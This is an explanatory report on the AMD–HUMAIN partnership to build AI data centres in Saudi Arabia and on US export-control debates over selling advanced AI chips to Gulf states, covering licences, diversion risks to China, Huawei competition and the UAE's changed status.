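# The AMD–HUMAIN partnership and the debate over exporting AI chips to the Gulf

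## What did AMD and HUMAIN agree to, and how much has been built?

AMD, an American chipmaker, and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, agreed to build AI data centres, chiefly in Saudi Arabia. They announced the partnership on 13 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, and put its size at up to $10 billion and 500 megawatts over five years. It was one of the deals from that tour in which US firms promised Gulf states far more advanced AI chips than Washington had previously let them buy. Supporters say the deals tie a wealthy region to American technology, while critics say they move a strategic industry abroad and may give China access to chips it is not allowed to buy.

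AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), based in Santa Clara, California, sells AI chips under the name Instinct. AI chips are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies install by the thousand to train AI models and run them for users. Nvidia leads the market, and its Blackwell chips were its top models when AMD and HUMAIN made their deal. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power and develop AI models and applications, with Tareq Amin as chief executive. According to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), the oil company Saudi Aramco has since acquired 49% of HUMAIN, leaving the fund with 51%. HUMAIN's nearest counterpart is G42, the state-linked AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

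The industry measures a data centre's size by the electric power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts. This is a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 500 megawatts would power about 175,000 chips.

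### The announcement of May 2025

In the joint press release, AMD (2025) wrote that "the parties" would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts of AI computing over the next five years. HUMAIN agreed to handle the data centres, the power systems and the fibre links between sites. AMD agreed to supply Instinct GPUs, EPYC central processors, Pensando networking chips, Ryzen AI chips for personal devices, and ROCm, the open software that lets programmers run AI workloads on AMD hardware. The network was to stretch from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so some of the 500 megawatts might be installed in the United States, but AMD did not say how much.

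This was an investment plan rather than a purchase order. The release contains no chip count, price per chip or delivery schedule, and it doesn't divide the $10 billion between the two companies. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called it "our investment with HUMAIN", which suggests that AMD would help pay for its own chips. The words "up to" precede the dollar figure in the main text and the megawatt figure in the cautionary statement for investors, so neither is a minimum. In the same statement, AMD listed export rules and licensing requirements among the factors that could cause results to differ from its expectations.

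A budget of $10 billion for 500 megawatts comes to $20 million per megawatt, or about $57,000 per chip at 350 chips per megawatt. That looks tight if it was meant to pay for everything, including each chip's share of the servers, network, cooling, building and power supply. But without a list of what the parties counted, it is hard to conclude much from the figure.

The only promise with a near-term deadline was "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a million trillion calculations per second. AI chips do much of their work with low-precision numbers, and at that precision a single recent chip performs several thousand trillion calculations per second, so a few hundred chips make an exaflop. AMD did not state which precision it meant. If it meant low precision, about a thousand chips would have met the promise, well under 1% of the number that 500 megawatts can support.

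### Why the chips needed a licence

AMD signed an agreement with HUMAIN in May 2025, but it needed a US export licence to ship the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, grants these licences for sales to a given buyer, often with conditions. BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and in October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. One worry was diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. The controls depend on a chip's performance, not its brand. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) lists AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's Blackwell among the chips they cover, and HUMAIN now runs the MI355X, a faster version of the MI350X design.

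In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added a worldwide system to these controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes three tiers of country. Companies from the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 close partners, could get chips with little trouble. The bottom tier held Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS would by default refuse applications to export chips there. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, were in the middle tier.

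Each middle-tier country would have had a quota of 790 million points of "total processing performance", BIS's score for a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU, scores about 15,800 points, so the quota equalled about 50,000 of them. (Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".) A government that gave Washington certain assurances could have doubled its quota. BIS would have approved licences by default while quota remained and refused them once it ran out.

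The rule also gave allowances to individual companies. A firm like HUMAIN could apply to become a validated end user in a particular country, with its own computing allowance there, if it accepted security measures and vetting by several US agencies. Cloud companies based in top-tier countries could seek a broader status that let them build in middle-tier countries without a fixed cap, provided they kept no more than 25% of their total computing power in that tier and no more than 7% in any one country. American firms with this status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Each buyer could have ordered up to about 1,700 high-end GPUs a year without a licence.

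A plan the size of AMD and HUMAIN's would have exceeded these limits. It would have needed about 175,000 chips, more than even the doubled quota for all of Saudi Arabia, and a current chip scores well above an H100. HUMAIN would have had to win and keep a company allowance to come close to 500 megawatts.

The Trump administration removed that obstacle just before the deal. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. This removed the quota, but the 2023 licence requirement, which predated the rule, remained in force. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* attributes Washington's bargaining power in the Gulf deals to the restrictions already in place on chip exports to the region.

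The Diffusion Rule legally lasted another eighteen months. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still in effect and said it knew of no step Commerce had taken to repeal it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce had published two versions of its May 2025 press release, one in which it "announced" a rescission and one in which it "initiated" one.

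This mattered because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, BIS had moved part of its 2023 controls into the text of the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Once BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters had reason to ask which of the older requirements remained in force. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement covering Chinese-owned customers in third countries still applied. It still treated the Diffusion Rule as a rule BIS was choosing not to enforce.

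That guidance is out of date on the rule's status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The new rule mainly covers remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it also restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries. Saudi Arabia is in one of these groups, so AMD still needs a licence to ship advanced chips to HUMAIN. The UAE no longer faces that requirement, because Commerce moved it to a more favoured group in July 2026.

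### The authorisation of November 2025

HUMAIN waited six months for its first large clearance. In late October 2025, Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported that the company still lacked approval, though Amin was "confident" of getting it. He had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise to buy nothing from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised HUMAIN and G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300s. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) specifies that the figure applies to each company separately. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not list. BIS was discussing the requirements with them and would monitor compliance. G42 was to run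 its chips under a compliance system it had designed, the Regulated Technology Environment, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

No public source says whether this authorisation covers AMD's chips, and none reports a separate licence for them. The wording allows for it, since the "equivalent" of 35,000 Nvidia chips could include chips of another make. Some accounts leave out "equivalent". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), for example, describes the approval as one for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Amin's reaction also points towards Nvidia. In the post that Middle East AI News quoted, he gave thanks for approvals for Nvidia's GPUs and did not mention AMD.

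AMD's chips have since gone into service in Saudi Arabia, so BIS presumably licensed them. If they count towards the 35,000, every AMD chip HUMAIN installs reduces the number of Nvidia chips it can install. If AMD instead had its own licence, HUMAIN may receive more American computing power than Commerce has announced.

### From the joint venture to the first working systems

On the day of the authorisation, AMD and HUMAIN expanded their plan and brought in Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment. AMD (2025) announced that the three companies would form and invest in a joint venture to deploy up to 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in Saudi Arabia by 2030, with AMD and Cisco as its exclusive technology partners. That doubled the capacity in the May plan, with roughly the same end date. AMD gave no new dollar figure, but at the May rate a gigawatt would cost $20 billion.

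The venture was to begin operating in 2026. Its first phase would use 100 megawatts of AMD's MI450, a chip in the upcoming MI400 series, but AMD did not give a separate completion date for that phase. The American Bazaar, citing a Reuters interview, reported that the first 100 megawatts already had a customer in Luma AI, a start-up that makes video-generating models. HUMAIN also led a $900 million funding round for Luma, which makes the contract weaker evidence of demand.

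On 31 August 2026, as the Leap technology exhibition opened in Saudi Arabia, AMD (2026) announced that MI355X chips, linked by Cisco equipment, were live and serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". HUMAIN rents out the chips for both training and running models. The National reported the launch in much the same terms as the companies' release, which did not include the number of chips or megawatts.

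Amin said that HUMAIN would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026. This is the best available figure, but it is a target for the year, not a count of the GPUs running in August. Middle East AI News reported it along with Su's remark that the site is AMD's largest cluster outside the United States for inference, which means running finished models.

Each MI355X can draw up to 1,400 watts, so as a rough estimate, 13,000 of them need about 18 megawatts for the chips alone. Servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 37 megawatts, using the ratio Just Security gives for Nvidia's systems. At the end of 2026, about a third of the way through the five years, HUMAIN would therefore have between 4% and 7% of the 500 megawatts in the original plan.

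| Promise | Made in | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-exaflop capacity | May 2025 | Early 2026 | AMD announced live systems on 31 August 2026, roughly half a year late |
| 500 MW for up to $10 billion | May 2025 | 2030 | About 18 to 37 MW if all 13,000 GPUs arrive this year; AMD gave no spending figure at the launch |
| Joint venture in operation | November 2025 | 2026 | HUMAIN has customers on AMD chips; AMD did not make clear whether the venture owns those systems |
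| First phase: 100 MW of MI450 chips | November 2025 | No separate date | Not built; the companies now plan up to 250 MW of MI400-series chips from 2027 |
| Up to 1 GW | November 2025 | 2030 | "On track", according to AMD |

The exaflop promise is the closest to being met. The computing capacity came late, but several thousand MI355X chips would exceed the promised amount many times over. The 100-megawatt phase is harder to judge. In August AMD described the next phase as up to 250 megawatts, with installation starting in 2027 and the first capacity due in the second half of that year. It did not mention the earlier figure or say whether the larger phase replaces it. Planned capacity has grown, but the new generation of chips has not yet arrived, and the systems running today use the previous generation.

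AMD gave no reason for the change. The licensing delay may have contributed, as may the war with Iran, which has disrupted Gulf ports and delayed shipments, according to Just Security. If 35,000 GB300s use about 100 megawatts, then 250 megawatts of newer chips is at least two and a half times what Commerce authorised for HUMAIN in November 2025. The 2027 phase will need a new licence unless BIS has already granted unannounced permission.

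AMD's planned share of HUMAIN's business is also smaller than Nvidia's. HUMAIN has spoken of 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and it received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, months before AMD's systems went live. In October 2026 it added an Nvidia plan of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Of that, 50 megawatts is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

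HUMAIN's target across all suppliers is 3 gigawatts by 2030. The venture with AMD and Cisco would supply up to a third of that. Even if the 250-megawatt phase arrives in full and on time, the three companies will have to add more than 700 megawatts in the roughly three years that remain to reach the full third. Arab News reported that Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed in November 2026 to provide some of the money, $667 million for GPUs, substations and grid connections.

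## Could the chips, or their computing power, end up serving China?

An AMD chip in Saudi Arabia could benefit China in three ways. Someone could smuggle it into China. A Chinese company could rent it remotely. Or Chinese partners, equipment or staff could give China access to the AI models and technology inside the data centre. Licence conditions work fairly well against smuggling, less well against remote rental and least well against leaks of models and technology.

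### Moving the chips to China

A smuggler can divert chips from a licensed buyer only by redirecting a shipment before it arrives or taking servers out of the data centre. The smuggler then has to send them through another country under false paperwork and find a Chinese buyer who can run them without the maker's support. BIS can make this harder by requiring the licensed buyer to report each chip's serial number and location, admit inspectors and ask permission before moving anything. Repeated inspections would reveal a loss, though only after it had happened. Electronic location checks, the subject of the Chip Security Act, could detect a loss sooner.

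Defenders of the Gulf deals think this risk is small. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that the newest systems are eight-foot racks weighing two tons, so an inspector can easily check that they are still in place. That is persuasive for Nvidia's GB300s, which come 72 to a rack. It is a little less persuasive for the AMD chips now running in Saudi Arabia, because AMD supplies the MI355X on boards of eight that fit into much smaller servers, and a thief could carry one away in a van. HUMAIN's planned 13,000 chips would fill about 1,600 of these servers, which an inspector could still count.

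The defenders also point out that suspected smuggling has centred on Southeast Asia. BIS seems to agree. In November 2026 it added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Saudi Arabia's absence from that list proves little, since exporters already needed a licence to ship there. The UAE's absence means more, because BIS could have used the list to tighten the UAE controls it had loosened in July, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

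There appears to be no public report of chips diverted from HUMAIN. But HUMAIN received its first Blackwell chips only in December 2025, and Commerce has published no findings from its monitoring, so the clean record is short and hard to check.

### Renting the chips from abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips remotely through a cloud company. The developer, or a subsidiary or reseller acting for it, opens an account, uploads its data and code, trains a model and downloads the result. The chips never leave their racks, so an inspector who counts them will find nothing wrong. Sacks's argument is a good answer to smuggling, but it doesn't address this remote use.

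This was also legal for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre could therefore serve customers in a country even if shipping the chips there required a licence. BIS could still restrict rentals through the conditions on a buyer's licence, but it has not published the conditions on HUMAIN's.

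Such a condition can require the operator to identify its customers and their owners, limit how much computing they rent, and keep records for BIS. A customer can evade the identity check by using a shell company, and the operator often can't tell what a customer is computing. The amount of computing is harder to hide, because training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, and the operator needs to know that to bill the customer.

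Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wanted to stop Chinese customers from using exported chips to train advanced models or to do military or intelligence work. But in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025), they opposed a complete ban on Chinese use, arguing that the United States benefits when Chinese customers depend on foreign cloud services. They also conceded that tens of thousands of chips are enough for nuclear weapons modelling, and that limiting exports to below that level would be impractical because clusters of that size are widely available to rent.

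Little is known about who rents from HUMAIN. The companies describe the customers on its AMD systems as "in the Kingdom and beyond", which could mean almost anyone. The large customers that have become public, Luma AI and the unnamed buyer of 50 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, are American.

### The Megaspeed comparison

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. This is an allegation, not a court finding.

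Nvidia said in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion, and described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud operating within US rules. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November 2026, returned to the post on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

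Even Megaspeed's nationality is unclear. Johnson calls it Chinese, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it is based in Singapore. This matters because since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company whose parent is Chinese, wherever the company is located. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, unlicensed sales to it were illegal even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. If the parent was Singaporean, Megaspeed could have bought the chips without a licence and rented them to Chinese customers, and a site visit would have found nothing improper.

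Unlike Megaspeed, HUMAIN belongs to the Saudi state and its largest oil company and needs a licence for its advanced chips. It also wants to buy far more of them. All of this gives it much more to lose from being caught smuggling, but it could rent chips to Chinese customers just as easily.

### Leaks through partners, equipment and staff

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. These are stored in files that anyone with the right permissions on the servers can copy. A thief might obtain them through a Chinese supplier's networking equipment, a contractor's maintenance account, or an employee willing to pass on files. The risk grows if American companies run their own models on HUMAIN's chips, since a thief would then gain finished American models as well as computing time.

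BIS can require an operator to exclude certain suppliers, vet its staff and meet a cybersecurity standard. Inspectors can check for banned equipment fairly reliably. Copying of a model is much harder to detect, because the original file stays where it was. An operator may learn of the theft only when a similar model appears elsewhere, if at all.

The AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS removed the category when it rescinded the rule, as Morrison Foerster explains. Protection of model weights in Saudi Arabia therefore depends mainly on HUMAIN's licence conditions and on the precautions its American customers take.

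### Saudi Arabia's ties to Chinese technology

Saudi Arabia has not chosen between American and Chinese suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. At the Leap exhibition in 2026, where AMD announced that its chips were live, Tencent and other Chinese companies announced investments. ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, is working with the Saudi telecom operator Mobily to build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East (Warner, 2026, *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*). *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that a senior Saudi official praised a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation during the week of the exhibition.

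Saudi money has also gone into Chinese AI. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models. In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, saying it had helped China's military modernise. Aramco has since become a minority owner of HUMAIN, with almost half of the company, though this doesn't mean that HUMAIN shares anything with Zhipu.

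Saudi Arabia's research ties with China predate the AMD–HUMAIN partnership. In 2023, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, which runs the country's best-known academic supercomputers, developed the Arabic language model AceGPT with researchers from two institutions in Shenzhen. Joint research is ordinary in AI, and AceGPT's developers published their work. Such research becomes an export control concern if visiting or remote collaborators can use restricted chips.

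HUMAIN has gone further than the Saudi state in distancing itself from China. Amin's promise to buy nothing from Huawei is clear, and an inspector could check it. But it covers only purchases from Huawei, which leaves open whether HUMAIN may use other Chinese suppliers or rent computing power to Chinese customers. It also does not bind Mobily, Aramco or the universities.

Much of the evidence that critics cite about "the Gulf" concerns the UAE. The Emirati company G42 used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, before it said it was cutting those ties. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. One can read this as a warning about Gulf companies or as proof that American pressure works on them. HUMAIN did not exist at the time, so its suppliers, owners and customers need separate scrutiny.

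### What changed in 2026

In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some American chips to China itself. It had previously refused such licences by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now considers applications case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is older and less powerful than Blackwell, and for equivalent or weaker chips.

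The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. It may send China no more than half the computing power it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also describe how the buyer will screen remote users and list the users from China and several other countries that the buyer intends to serve. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment, and that a cloud provider may not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

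This makes smuggling of older chips less of a concern, because a Chinese company that can buy H200s with a licence has less reason to smuggle them out of Saudi Arabia. The concern about HUMAIN largely remains, since its MI355X chips perform about two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H200 at the same precision. Chinese developers who are limited to H200s at home might even find the better chips in the Gulf more attractive. Oddly, BIS has published its requirements for Chinese buyers of H200s but not for Saudi buyers of Blackwells.

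In its guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, BytePlus could not import such chips from the US for its Saudi project without a licence. But HUMAIN has Saudi owners, so this requirement did not prevent it from buying chips and renting them to ByteDance. BIS also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that BIS had not defined the term.

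The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule it filed on 16 November. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this rule to data centres "wherever located", based on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. The rule took effect on 19 November, with a 90-day grace period for data centres that were already serving such customers. Johnson mistakenly describes it as a restriction on data centres in countries under arms embargo, and Inquisitr mistakenly gives its start as 90 days away.

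A Saudi operator therefore has several new obligations:

- It has to investigate its customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. AMD has to do the same before it ships, and needs a licence for this use if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to Chinese companies.
- If the operator takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, it needs a licence of its own, even though nothing has moved.
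- If it was already serving one before the rule came out, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will judge applications case by case, so this is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The exemption could matter for a company like ByteDance, whose main products depend on these systems.

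Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s, or perhaps 200 to 300 MI355Xs, around 2% of the AMD chips that HUMAIN planned to install in 2026. BIS counts data centres that are networked to work as one as a single total, so HUMAIN probably can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across its sites.

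A customer can still do a lot below that limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the limit does constrain a company trying to train one with a single supplier. But a company that rented slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators would seem to stay outside the rule.

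Enforcement will depend heavily on what operators learn about their customers and choose to disclose. To encourage governments to help, BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. BIS may also have to defend the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### How HUMAIN's known conditions compare with Carnegie's list

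Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published their proposed safeguards on 16 May 2025, three days after AMD and HUMAIN announced their deal. They wanted legal guarantees from the host government and a way to verify them. The table compares their main proposals with what the public knows about HUMAIN.

| Proposed safeguard | Publicly known position of HUMAIN |
|---|---|
| Cut financial and ownership ties to China and other US adversaries, and remove their technology | Amin promised to buy nothing from Huawei; no published condition covers other Chinese suppliers or investors |
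| Follow US National Security Agency guidance on AI security, and meet a standard equal to that for federal contractors handling unclassified data | Commerce requires "rigorous" security but has not named a standard |
| Restrict remote training of advanced models by Chinese customers, and military or intelligence use | No published HUMAIN condition; the November 2026 rule requires a licence above the threshold |
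| Get US permission before re-exporting or transferring chips | US export regulations already require this for Saudi Arabia |
| Report regularly on chip locations and security, and cooperate with investigations | Commerce requires reporting but has not published its content or frequency |
| Limit Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors | No published commitment |
| Consider joint ventures with US companies where a few firms receive large shipments | AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced one, but it is unclear whether it owns the chips now in use |

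HUMAIN's actual conditions could satisfy most of this list. Governments and companies often keep security arrangements confidential, sometimes for good reasons, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected many details to stay secret. The investment row is the most doubtful because a limit there would also have to bind the Public Investment Fund and Aramco, and Commerce has announced conditions only for HUMAIN.

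Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington's best means of enforcement was the threat to refuse future licences, because AI chips last only three to five years. That threat should be especially strong against HUMAIN while it has built little of what it plans. The threat will probably weaken as HUMAIN fills its data centres, and it works only if BIS can discover violations.

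## What does the United States gain or risk by placing AI computing in the Gulf?

The threat to refuse future licences works only if HUMAIN has no other good supplier. Supporters of the Gulf deals often argue that HUMAIN does have one, and that it would turn to Huawei if the United States refused to sell. But the more easily Huawei could replace AMD and Nvidia, the less influence Washington gets from selling their chips.

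### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

David Sacks argued in 2025 that turning Gulf states away would push them towards China. AI developers and cloud companies had said much the same about the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). Losing the first sale could also mean losing later ones, because programmers adapt their software to one maker's chips, and a country that starts with Huawei's may find it costly to switch.

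Huawei has few chips to spare, however. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, 23 million H100-equivalents. The newest Ascend does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

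American officials may have underestimated Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Zafar in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000, though Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled in. The higher number changes little, because the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026 and still put Huawei at only 5% and then 4% of Nvidia's computing power. China also needs Huawei's Ascend chips at home, so sending them to Riyadh would leave fewer for Chinese developers.

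Huawei's export record is thin so far. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia but completed no deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. In August 2026 it bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, which would match at most about 1,000 H100s. HUMAIN's planned AMD chips for 2026 would match more than 30,000 H100s. Still, the State Department responded to the Egyptian bid by starting to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

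Malaysia is better evidence for the defenders. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth about $494 million but had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). It was considering the Ascend 910C, even though the United States had warned that using that chip anywhere could violate US export rules. Price may also help Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's top Ascend chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than calculation speed when a company runs a finished model.

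The Huawei argument is therefore plausible for small government projects, where a few thousand chips are enough. It is much weaker for the AMD–HUMAIN plan, because Huawei would have to use about half of a year's production to match the computing power of the planned 500 megawatts.

### Does selling chips buy influence?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the chip approvals keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and cloud services. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE. HUMAIN operates its own data centres, so American influence in Saudi Arabia depends more on the company's need for replacement chips.

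*Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, calls the new policy "almost impossible to reverse" because adversaries can more easily reach American hardware and software that is abroad. This is right about anything an adversary has already copied, but less convincing about the chips, which soon become outdated.

HUMAIN buys American chips and has pledged to avoid Huawei. But in September 2026 it unveiled an Arabic language model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). If the United States wants Gulf countries to adopt American AI as a whole, selling them chips has not been enough.

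### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

Washington's treatment of the UAE is the clearest test of the influence argument so far. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the country into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes long-standing NATO allies. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also says the UAE has reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

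Just Security argued that the United States had given up oversight for little in return. G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier licences, which had also limited Chinese customers' remote access to its data centres. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia.

The UAE's new export-control status "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) still requires a licence to export advanced chips to the UAE, except to approved recipients: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. Exports to other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, need a licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades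 UAE Export Control Status* (2026), G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends it or they "become US companies", a phrase that BIS did not define.

The lawyers are right about the scope, but the critics' point still holds because G42 is the most important Emirati buyer. The expiry date gives Washington some leverage over G42. BIS's November rule on remote access undid part of the damage but did not restore the other conditions in G42's earlier licences.

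Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status, and exports to HUMAIN still need a licence. The UAE was the first Arab country to gain that status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Just Security predicted that Saudi Arabia would seek a similar arrangement, though there appears to be no public report that it has done so. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf states.

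The difference between the two countries fits the idea that Washington uses chips to reward alignment, but it is weaker evidence that chips create alignment. The UAE was already a close military partner before the 2025 deals. Washington loosened its controls in July, when it wanted Emirati help in a war, which suggests that the UAE can influence Washington too.

### Energy, money and speed

Soliman also argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that the Gulf offers cheap energy, state funds willing to spend $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. At that rate, 500 megawatts would cost $15–25 billion, well above the $10 billion that AMD and HUMAIN announced.

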